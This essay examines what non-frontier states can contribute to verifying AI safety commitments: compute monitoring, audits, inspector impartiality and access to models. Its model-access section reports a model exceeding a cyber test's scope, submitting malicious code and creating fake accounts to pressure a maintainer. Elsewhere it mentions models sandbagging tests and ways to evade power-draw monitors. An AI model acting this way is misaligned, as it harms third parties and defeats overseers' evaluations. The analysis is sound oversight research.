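# What states without frontier AI laboratories can contribute to verifying AI safety

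## What verification means and which states are non-frontier

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, almost all in the United States and China. Those companies and their governments have made commitments to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, and report accidents. Verification means checking whether they keep such commitments. States without a frontier company face the same risks as everyone else, and they can help with verification in several ways.

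Non-frontier states also have reasons to want their own evidence. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that American companies make the strongest models in late 2026, and that the United States and China command a large share of the top researchers, computing power and investment. Earlier in the year, the American developer Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version, and barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions, but a foreign government that had relied on its own use of Mythos to judge the dangers would have immediately lost its source of evidence.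 Such a government also cannot easily build a rival model to study instead. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone.

### Verifying a single pledge

A company might pledge to halt any training run at 10²⁶ computing operations until an outside body has tested the model. This limit is realistic because Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's 2025 law on frontier AI, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares draft international agreements that would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.

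What it means to verify this pledge depends on how verification is defined. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define it as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and give a training compute figure as an example. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, write about treaties and define it as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief of June 2025, defines it more loosely as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. None of the three settles what counts as evidence, so a company could "confirm" its own figure by publishing a spreadsheet. A stricter definition is that verification means checking, with evidence that the checked party cannot easily fake, whether that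 party is keeping a stated commitment. The commitment must also be concrete, because an inspector can check a promise to stop at 10²⁶ but not a promise to develop AI responsibly. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, treat translating governance goals into checkable claims as a task in itself.

An evaluation measures what a model can do and how it behaves. The outside test in the pledge is an evaluation, and it can go well even if the company breaks the pledge, for instance by giving the testers a smaller model than the one it trained. Verification covers the facts around the test: how large the training run was, whether the company paused, and whether the tested model is the one it trained.

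Monitoring means continuous observation, such as with a meter on a data centre's power supply. The readings help verify the pledge only when someone compares them with what the company declared. An audit is broader. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, and their version combines verification with evaluation. The auditor might check compute logs and interview staff to confirm the size of the run, then judge the quality of the company's testing programme.

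Enforcement begins after a violation is detected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates it from verification. Nuclear practice does the same, since the International Atomic Energy Agency reports apparent breaches and leaves the penalties to states. The distinction is less clear for chips that block forbidden jobs, because they detect a violation and stop it in one step. An agreement can define a company's refusal to admit inspectors as a violation in itself, or presume that the refusal conceals one.

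Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks, and a company that cheats will exploit the weakest. Suppose the company declares that its largest run stopped at 8 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold. Inspectors must first confirm that this run produced the model in question, and then confirm the model's properties, including any test results. Third, they must account for everything else the company's known data centres did in those months, since a second run could have taken place in the unexplained hours. Fourth, they must establish that the company has no hidden data centre. Most of the difficulty lies in the last two checks, because both require proving that something did not happen.

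### What outsiders can check in late 2026

An outsider might want to check four things: the amount and use of compute, the properties of a model, a company's safety practices, and its incident reports. The UN brief lists as verifiable, in mid-2025 or soon after, the amount of compute and its division between training and inference (running a finished model), the location of chips, the origin of training data, and a developer's compliance with safety testing and mitigation protocols. The inner workings of a model are the exception, because interpretability, the science of reading a network's internals, is not good enough for anyone to demonstrate them reliably to another party.

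Harack and colleagues, writing a month later, were more pessimistic about compute. They concluded that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations if they adopted them immediately, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The two documents differ mainly in their assumptions. Harack and colleagues allow for rapid algorithmic progress, training spread over many small sites, and rules that cover secret government uses of AI. The brief's list suits a developer who cooperates, and the board adds that rivals would need much more secure hardware.

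Compute is still the most promising place to start, because chips are physical and countable. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The research group Epoch AI, whose data they use, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Whether anyone can rule out a secret training run depends heavily on the threshold in the pledge, and also on how hard a state tries to hide its sites. An H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need some 290 days to reach the pledge's 10²⁶ operations. A thousand of them, in a building that looks ordinary from above, would need almost eight years, but only a month if the threshold were 10²⁴. If a state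 actively conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

Finding out what known chips are doing is harder than finding the chips, but the best recent laboratory result is encouraging. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used an external coil to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into an AI chip, and fitted a statistical model only to the permitted work. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even under five kinds of disguise, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of legitimate work. But if the operator secretly trains during the reference recording, the monitor can miss later training with no sign that anything is wrong. At the same false-alarm rate, 10,000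 individually monitored chips would also set off more than a thousand false alarms an hour.

Another mismatch is that the pledge permits training up to a limit, so somebody has to measure the training as well as detect it. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes confirming that chips run only permitted models from confirming that training stays within agreed restrictions. The second task is arguably more demanding, but has the advantage of letting some training continue.

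Company records could supply the count. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log the chip-hours of every workload. They say the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to game it, but they expect extra auditing measures to hold the error to about 6 per cent. That error is small for a disclosure about how a company divides up its compute, but large for a pledge about a single run: if a company uses 10²⁷ operations a year, 6 per cent is 6 × 10²⁵. Where no method gives enough assurance, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) has the operator switch the chips off, with inspectors or some other approved method continually confirming that they stay off.

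Testers with access to a model can measure its behaviour, although a capable model may deliberately underperform in a test. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on cryptographic proofs of a model's identity, which let a provider commit to one model and then show that each response came from it. Such a proof could establish that customers are using the same model that the outside body tested, but it would not reveal how much compute went into training the model.

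Auditors check safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. Access limits what any auditor can verify. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four levels of assurance. Level 1, the peak of current practice, relies heavily on information from the company. Level 2 uses more non-public information and examines the organisation as a whole. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. An auditor in 2026 can confirm that a company has a testing procedure and, with the company's cooperation, that staff followed it for a particular model, but must still trust that the company showed them every model.

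Incident reports raise the same problem of completeness. A verifier may be able to confirm what a company reports by checking logs or asking the people harmed, but can learn little from them about what the company left out. Independent records help. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs, and its record does not depend on a developer's willingness to disclose.

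### The six layers

Baker and colleagues looked for ways to make checks on large-scale compute hold up between states that distrust each other. Their answer is redundancy, in the form of six largely independent layers:

- **Security features in chips** log what the chips do, which gives the fullest view but leaves the verifier dependent on chip designs and suppliers it may not trust.
- **Network taps** intercept the data that passes between chips, so that a verifier can look for discrepancies with the declared use.
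- **Analog sensors** measure things like power draw, while separate trusted chips re-run samples of the declared work to see whether the totals add up.
- **Whistleblower programmes** give staff a protected way to report violations, and could start soon.
- **Interviews** with personnel may bring out inconsistencies, unless the people involved lie well.
- **National intelligence** needs no cooperation from the other side, but third parties have trouble verifying what it finds.

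The layers that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group of cheaters. The layers that rely on chips and devices will probably remain possible to circumvent until much more engineering is done. Kimpson's coil belongs to the sensor layer. On the network side, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for collecting raw evidence of compute use, which a verifier would still have to interpret.

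### Which states count as non-frontier

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define an "AI middle power" by its position in the industry rather than its wealth. It hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate models as they are developed, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy them. That leverage is modest so far, since outside the EU none of the twenty jurisdictions imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. "Non-frontier state" is a broader term for any state where no frontier AI developer is based. It does not require a market or influence, because a small country with little of either can still provide trained inspectors or a laboratory site.

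Schwab and colleagues count a country as hosting a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model using at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in SB 53. France and Canada are their boundary cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but third-party estimates put their compute below the threshold. The classification therefore depends on figures that outsiders cannot yet verify well, and a single larger training run could change it. Because the threshold is fixed while the frontier advances, a state might also cross it one day with a model far behind the best. Brundage and colleagues avoid this problem by counting as frontier anything no more than a year behind the state of the art. Their boundary moves constantly, but it is the better guide for verification, which mainly concerns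 the companies competing at the frontier. SB 53's threshold is useful as a rough test for identifying those companies.

The United Kingdom is the hardest state to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and helps to build Google's frontier models. Schwab and colleagues still include the UK among the states without a frontier developer, which makes sense only if developers are classified by their parent company's headquarters, which for DeepMind is in California. This is reasonable because the parent controls what the group trains and releases, and the June episode showed that the US government can tell American developers whom to serve. The UK therefore counts as a non-frontier state, with the reservation that British law applies to DeepMind's London offices and staff, giving the UK legal power over a frontier developer that few other states in the sample have.

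South Korea and the United Arab Emirates also have home-grown general-purpose models, including Naver's and LG's in Korea and the Falcon series in Abu Dhabi. Schwab and colleagues count both countries as hosting no frontier developer. Their role in AI hardware sets them apart. Two of the three firms that make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, SK Hynix and Samsung, are Korean, and the Emirates are building very large data centres with American partners. A foreign company could train a frontier model in such data centres, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers may rent capacity abroad to get around hardware checks. A state that hosts the machines remains non-frontier, because the developer decides what to train on them, but it may itself be subject to inspection.

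The roles open to these states match the four checks fairly closely. Their safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI, can examine a model's properties before and after release, alone or through their international network. A state can host a neutral evaluation body, or the monitoring equipment and secure data centres that a verifier uses to compare declarations with readings. It can supply third-party inspectors, who belong to neither the inspected party nor its rival. The few states that control a step in chip production can help track how many new chips exist and where they go, which limits how many could end up in undeclared data centres.

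## Does having no frontier laboratory make a state a better verifier?

A state that builds no frontier models has no company of its own to protect when it inspects someone else's. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, an article that the Australian think tank published in September 2026, uses this to present Australia as a natural verifier of a future agreement to slow AI development, such as a cap on the compute that anyone may spend on training a model. Its argument has four premises:

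1. A state with frontier laboratories may go easy on them, or use inspections to spy on its rivals' methods.
2. A state without laboratories has neither motive, because it has no company to favour and no frontier programme that a stolen secret could improve.
3. The parties to an agreement will therefore trust it more.
4. It is competent to do the work.

The article concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally because it is an American ally. It proposes that Australia contribute to a multilateral body rather than act as the sole verifier.

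### Motives for spying and favouritism

Spying under cover of inspection has happened before. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) spent most of the 1990s searching for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes. In 1996, American technicians installed equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (1999) summarises press reports that the technicians also hid antennas in the equipment, without UNSCOM's knowledge, to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* (1999), such reports may have fatally undermined the commission's credibility.

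This supports the first premise but weakens the second. The United States wanted military intelligence about an enemy and had no need to copy Iraqi weapons. A state can have such a motive, or act on an ally's behalf, without any comparable programme of its own. Vest and Madsen (1999) relayed the account of Scott Ritter, an American former inspector, who said he had asked Australia for a specialist in intelligence collection. By Ritter's account, the specialist went to Baghdad in July 1998 and soon told him that the work looked like a massive intelligence operation outside UNSCOM's mandate. Even if his account is wrong, Australia's alliance with the United States made it plausible, although Australia had no banned weapons programme that Iraqi secrets could have improved. *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, in Arms Control Today, notes that the commission's head at the time, Richard Butler,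 was an Australian diplomat. His nationality did not protect the commission from the charge of serving American intelligence.

A state with no domestic laboratory can also have a reason for favouritism, because its government can own part of a foreign one. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested in Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi's state-backed investor MGX has invested in OpenAI. A damaging finding about either company could cost its shareholders money. The second premise therefore supports only the weaker claim that a state without a laboratory lacks one important reason to cheat as an inspector, though it may have others.

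### Neutrality, impartiality and independence

Whether the parties will trust a state without a frontier laboratory to verify depends on three properties that are easy to confuse. A verifier is neutral if it takes no side in the parties' rivalry. It is impartial if it has no stake in the inspection's result. It is independent if no one can punish it for what it finds. Having no laboratory helps make a state impartial but does not make it more neutral, and it may make the state less independent, because the state then has to get its AI from a country it might one day accuse.

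| State | Neutral between the US and China? | Impartial about the result? | Independent of the parties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No: American ally | Partly: no frontier developer, but strong interests in American AI | Weakly: relies on American models, cloud services and defence |
| Switzerland | Mostly: belongs to no military alliance | Mostly: no frontier developer, though American ones have offices in Zurich | Partly: buys frontier models and chips abroad |
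| Singapore | Partly: works with both sides | Partly: state fund invests in Anthropic | Partly: relies on foreign models, chips and cloud companies |
| United Arab Emirates | Partly: deals with both, but builds data centres with American partners | Weakly: invests in OpenAI and builds its own models | Weakly: needs American chips for its data centres |

Australia's alliance treaty is only part of its difficulty. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) describes its place in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group, its hosting of the joint intelligence base at Pine Gap, and its part in AUKUS, the defence pact with Britain and the United States. Merchant wants to build on these ties by having Australia host data centres that train American frontier models and having its AI Safety Institute concentrate on national security evaluations, informed by intelligence on adversaries'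 capabilities. This plan conflicts with the Lowy Institute's proposal, because an institute that assesses Chinese capabilities for the Five Eyes could hardly present itself in Beijing as an impartial inspector. Hosting the training runs would also mean that inspectors need to visit Australia.

Switzerland has the best claim to neutrality of the four, and a long record of supervising an agreement between enemies. Since 1953 it has sent officers to the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, set up under the Korean armistice. Dodis, the research centre that publishes Swiss diplomatic documents, describes this as the Swiss army's oldest peace-support mission. But a neutral state may be easier to cut off from chips than an ally. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), American export rules announced in January 2025, and later withdrawn, allowed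 only a favoured group of countries to import frontier chips in large numbers. Australia was in that group, while Switzerland, Singapore and the Emirates were not.

Singapore is the most interesting case because its government works with the United States, China and the European Union on particular tasks without aligning fully with any of them. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls this strategy selective alignment. Tran argues that because great powers cannot see inside each other's AI systems, authority passes to institutions that certify, audit and document, which a capable intermediary state can supply. The evidence for Singapore is mostly about standards, such as its 2019 Model AI Governance Framework, which industry groups have used as a template. Writing a template gives Singapore real influence, but it is much less risky than announcing that the United States or China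 has broken a promise.

The United Arab Emirates has the weakest claim to impartiality. Fortune's *Cohere Aleph Alpha deal signals rise of AI middle powers* (2026) lists it among the countries trying to build "sovereign AI", meaning local models and infrastructure that offer an alternative to American and Chinese technology. It might still be valuable as a host for inspections, since so much hardware will be on its territory.

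It is unclear how long a state can stay neutral between the two powers. According to the AI Frontiers article, other states will have to choose a patron if the two powers treat AI mainly as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners. If the powers treat it more like oil and sell it widely, a state could keep buying from both. A state's neutrality therefore depends partly on the powers it would be checking.

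Supporting safety rules also doesn't make a state look neutral to everyone. In September 2026, Australia and Singapore signed a joint statement with Finland, Norway, Canada and the European Commission that AI must remain under human control. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) also reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called for a pact on AI between the United States and China, similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. A state can want rules without wanting a particular company to fail an inspection, but a government that opposes a slowdown may not accept that distinction.

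### Dependence on the states under inspection

Reliance on foreign AI is probably a more serious objection than alliances, because it applies to neutral states too. The June order against foreign use of Mythos hit even close partners. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note in *Access is Not Safety*, an August 2026 Uppsala University post, that the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO had gained access only ten days earlier. The order showed how quickly Washington could punish a state for an inspection, although it was not issued for that reason. According to Merchant, the United States also tied its technology deal with Britain to unrelated trade questions, which allowed it to suspend the deal as a punishment.

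Both China and the United States can put pressure on South Korea. The country sent more than half of its semiconductor exports to China in 2024, according to Tran, while Samsung and SK Hynix needed American waivers to keep supplying US equipment to their Chinese factories. In mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke those waivers. Tran argues that this position gives South Korea bargaining power, since both powers would lose by alienating it. But because South Korea depends on both, a Korean inspector's report accusing either one could damage its economy.

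A state can reduce the danger by keeping models on its own machines. A foreign government cannot remotely switch off an open-weight model that the state has already downloaded, whether it came from an American or a Chinese company. But Merchant points out that open-weight models trail the frontier, and that privately supplied weights lose value unless the developer keeps sending new versions. Local copies would let a verifier finish an inspection after a cut-off, but its economy would still suffer the effects of falling behind.

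The better protection may be to have an international body, rather than one state, employ the inspectors and issue the findings. A government that wants to retaliate would then have no obvious single target. The parties could also promise in the agreement not to restrict an inspecting state's access to AI because of a finding. Compliance with that promise would also need checking, since a government can easily justify export restrictions on other grounds.

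### The wish to build frontier models

States that worry about dependence often want their own frontier models, but having them would undo the argument for trusting these states as verifiers. The most developed plan is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), a memo that Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey revisited in their Uppsala post. It concerns "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and compute, but not enough to sustain frontier development alone. According to the memo, these countries face a choice between dependency, in which they adopt foreign systems that others can restrict or manipulate, and weakness, in which they limit adoption and fall behind economically and militarily.

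The memo proposes a joint project, with CERN and Airbus among the models. Members would share the cost of training and pool their compute, researchers and specialised data. The case for the project is strongest on talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from outside the United States and China or work outside them. It is weak on compute, because in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 H100 chips and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The memo also projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028.

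Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey are more hopeful about pooling because new training methods let data centres in different countries work on the same model. They acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the newest of these methods at the scale of the largest frontier models, and that pooling does not create more chips. They also argue for pooling on safety grounds, because access to a finished model gives a country no say in how its developer trained it. They want members to influence decisions such as which behaviours training rewards.

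The plan has both advantages and drawbacks for verification. A successful partnership would make its members more independent, since Washington could no longer cut them off from the frontier, and would give them engineers with direct experience of large training runs. But they would also have a laboratory to favour and a programme that could benefit from rivals' secrets, so they would need to be inspected themselves. The temptation to spy could be greatest in the years before the project succeeds, because a country trying to catch up has more to gain from learning a leader's methods than a country with no such plans.

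Australia shows how quickly a state's position can change. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Kim and Brown (2026) see a speech by Albanese as a turning point towards building sovereign capability. Merchant considers frontier development unrealistic for the country, and cites an estimate that a serious attempt would cost around US$500 billion, against proposals for Australia to spend A$4.5–5 billion over five years. On those figures, Australia is unlikely to acquire a frontier laboratory, but it could still acquire a national champion that its government wants to see succeed.

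One reply is that some bridge powers could join the partnership while others stay outside and supply inspectors. Another is that limiting what any inspector can learn makes an ambitious state less of a risk. The partnership could also accept inspection of its own training runs from the start, so that its members would be asking others to accept only what they had already accepted.

### How much impartiality is worth

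Governments can do more about competence than about the other premises. Australia has a good base in the nuclear field. Its Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) oversees nuclear and chemical treaty obligations and researches verification techniques, and the country hosts 21 stations of the network that detects nuclear tests. Its work on AI is only starting. Its AI Safety Institute began operating on 2 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. Merchant puts the institute's budget at A$7.5 million a year, compared with the equivalent of A$132 million for its British counterpart. The institute has an agreement with Anthropic on joint safety evaluations but, as the Lowy Institute acknowledges, no explicit mandate for verification, and nothing connects its work with ASNO's. In November the government announced a further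 body to apply mandatory AI safeguards, according to a Greek news report, Onalert's *Η Αυστραλία αναγγέλλει «υποχρεωτικές» δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). Authority over AI at home would not give Australia a right to inspect data centres abroad.

Few comparable states are further along. Schwab and colleagues found that governments in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had given almost none of their evaluation bodies the power to act on findings. An international verifier can report its findings and leave penalties to others, so this matters less than the lack of access and trained staff. States without frontier laboratories could still do some of the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centres as deployable now, although it takes a great deal of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

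An invented example shows how skill and impartiality combine. Suppose an agreement caps training compute, and before an inspection there is a 10 per cent chance that a company has broken the cap. An impartial inspector detects 80 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant companies. In 1,000 inspections, 100 companies are in violation, and the inspector misses 20 of them. Of the 900 compliant companies, 855 receive a clean report. So 20 of the 875 clean reports are wrong, and the chance of a violation after a clean report is 2.3 per cent.

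An inspector with the same skill who hides half of the violations found would report only 40 violators and give the other 60 clean reports. The chance of a violation after a clean report would then be 60 in 915, or 6.6 per cent. An impartial inspector who can detect only 40 per cent of violations leaves the same chance. Impartiality cannot replace competence, because a violation stays hidden whether the inspector overlooks it or conceals it.

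The calculation also gives a rough test of the Lowy Institute's argument. How informative a clean report is depends on the share of violations that the inspector both finds and reports. If a frontier state's inspectorate could find 80 per cent of violations and a newcomer 40 per cent, the frontier state would have to suppress more than half of its findings before the newcomer's clean reports became more informative.

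Suspicion of bias, however, does as much harm as actual bias, and this is the strongest argument for using states without laboratories. If the skilled inspector is honest but a rival government sees an even chance that the inspector would hide every violation, a clean report again leaves a 6.6 per cent chance of cheating in that government's estimate. An equally skilled inspector whom the government trusted would lower that to 2.3 per cent.

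Bias against the inspected company instead makes alarms less reliable. With the original inspector, there is a 64 per cent chance that an alarm reflects a real violation. If a hostile inspector invents enough evidence to raise alarms in 20 per cent of clean cases, that chance falls to 31 per cent, and the accused government can plausibly dismiss each accusation as politically motivated.

### Mixed teams and balanced distrust

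If no state is neutral, impartial and independent, the parties can instead combine inspectors with opposing biases. Each side then distrusts part of the team but trusts at least one member. The success of this approach, balanced distrust, depends heavily on the team's rules.

The Korean armistice is a warning that inspectors from states that did not fight in a conflict may still take sides. The United Nations side chose Swedes and Swiss for the supervisory commission, and the communist side chose Poles and Czechoslovaks. According to the American magazine Time, the teams moved freely in South Korea, but in the North their communist members obstructed inspection wherever violations occurred. The commission abandoned these inspections in 1956. Better Evidence Project's *Preventing Renewed Interstate Conflict On The Korean Peninsula* rates the combined impact of this commission and the Military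 Armistice Commission as limited, but credits them with helping to contain the conflict for more than four decades.

The Soviet Union wanted a similar arrangement for a nuclear test ban. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, held that there were neutral countries but no neutral men, and refused to accept a single neutral administrator. In 1961 Soviet negotiators demanded that a three-man "troika" control all aspects of the ban. Time's *Russia: A Bang in Asia* pointed out that this would have allowed the communist member to veto an inspection.

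In both cases, the power to block caused the trouble. Suppose the team in the example pairs a friendly inspector, who would hide half of the violations they find, with a hostile one, who would report them all, and both see the same evidence. The team still reports 80 of the 100 violations if either inspector can report alone, but only 40 if they must agree. A sensible rule would therefore let any member start an inspection and send a report, but require the report to include the evidence so that others can reject an invented accusation.

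After the UNSCOM affair, Springer reported, a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. Employing inspectors directly would help an Australian or Emirati inspector avoid being seen as a government's agent. But it would not have exposed the antennas hidden in equipment that American technicians had installed, so a mixed team would need to check its equipment as well as its members.

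The United States and China are unlikely to rely on such a team alone. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows each to conduct its own verification alongside the international body. Like older arms control treaties, it also commits the parties not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of remote observation. Under such an arrangement, a third state's inspectors can go where the rival's own inspectors would be unwelcome, and neither government has to take their word for everything, because each can compare their reports with what it already knows.

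## Getting access to models before and after release

A safety institute in any country can check only the parts of a frontier model it has access to. That access might range from an ordinary customer account to working inside the company. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of rules for evaluating general-purpose models, lists most of the options in between, including access through a programming interface, the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters), the machines that host it, and its internal state while it runs. The Commission may also ask for whatever access the company gives its own employees.

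### What each level of access can show

| Access | A claim it can support | What the tester must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product on sale usually refuses a certain kind of request | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Version without safeguards | The model failed at a dangerous task under serious testing | That the company will release this same model |
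| Internal records | The company ran the tests it describes | That the records are complete |
| Model weights | The model lacks an ability even after outsiders retrain it | How the company trained it, and what other models exist |
| Staff and training process | The company follows its safety procedures in practice | That nobody is concealing a separate project |

An ordinary customer can prove that a model does something harmful by making it do so once, but proving that it does not is much harder. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack, and the model refuses them all. A model that complied with 3 in every 1,000 such requests on average would still refuse all of them in about 5 per cent of such tests. The tester can therefore be fairly confident only that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000, which would allow up to 3,000 harmful answers per million such requests. Real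 attackers also search for wording that works, so they may succeed far more often than the tester did.

A refusal also reveals little about what the model could do if someone got around it. To find out, testers need a version without the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute had such a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when it asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute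 says that no real-world harm resulted.

Nine runs in 43 is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 11 and 35 per cent. The rate is also specific to this test, and customers using the model with its safeguards on might see such behaviour much less often. The test did establish that the model would take such actions when nothing stopped it, and a company could hardly dispute this after seeing the transcripts.

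The episode also shows that giving testers deeper access can itself create danger. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did, but has since changed that practice and strengthened its isolation and monitoring. A state that wants access to models without safeguards first needs a secure laboratory, and a developer would have good reason to refuse a state that lacked one.

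Verifying claims about what a company did requires internal records. Training logs can help show whether the company paused at 10²⁶ operations, as it had pledged, and whether the tested model came from the declared run. Test records can show whether the company's own testers found something it left out of its public report.

An evaluator with the weights can run a model on its own machines and retrain it to see whether a hidden ability emerges. It can also keep its test questions secret from the company, which could otherwise train the next version to pass them. When evaluators have less access, the Commission's rules address this problem by letting the Commission require a company to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. Thieves would also want the weights, so few developers of closed models are likely to give them to a foreign government. Any state with enough chips already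 has this level of access to open-weight models.

The length and timing of access also matter. Schwab and colleagues note that private evaluators told researchers their access was inconsistent and that they had days rather than weeks. A finding before release can persuade a company to add safeguards or delay the release. After release, the company can still fix its own product, but it cannot undo what customers have already done with it or recall published weights.

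### Access by agreement

The United Kingdom has made the most progress by asking companies for access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK's institute, set up in November 2023, has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The institute has no legal power to make companies share anything. Schwab and colleagues add that it tests only the models companies choose to submit and cannot require changes based on its findings.

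When Anthropic first restricted Mythos in the spring of 2026, it gave access to twelve partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, to more than forty other organisations and to the US government. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also got access and in April published an evaluation of the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks. The EU was offered access only after talks, and most other governments had no access. In the post *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton, who heads a British verification company and wants the government to invest in the field, writes that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing.

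Then, in September, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the first time the institute had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The reason became clearer two weeks later, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had tested them. An American official said that these were American companies and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The timing was bad for the institute, because Anthropic had just launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

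The administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the first report of the request. For Mythos 5.1 it lasted at least a month, since the press had reported the lack of access by 9 September. The reversal allows developers to share their models with the institute but does not require them to.

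A request to let American agencies test a model first can leave other countries' institutes without access before release. Chatham House describes an executive order from the start of June that asks developers to give US agencies 30 days with a model before releasing it. If the agencies use all 30 days and the developer releases the model the next day, an institute that has to wait its turn gets no time to test it before release. To keep its role, Britain would need the two governments to test in parallel or the developer to wait longer.

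Australia is in a weaker position. Its agreement with Anthropic on joint safety evaluations is a memorandum of understanding, which records the parties' intentions but is not normally enforceable in court. It can still be useful, because it settles in advance who talks to whom, and a company that ignored it would be expected to explain why. But it could not oblige Anthropic to defy an American order. Australia's institute also lacks the British institute's budget and its record of finding flaws that developers want to know about.

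### Access as a condition of selling

The European Union can demand access to general-purpose models under its 2024 AI Act, which lets the Commission evaluate them through its AI Office. *Article 92* of the Act, as amended by July 2026, lets the office evaluate a model to check whether the company is complying with the Act, if the documents it has already requested are insufficient. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. In either case, it must first consult a board of the member states, and its request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines.

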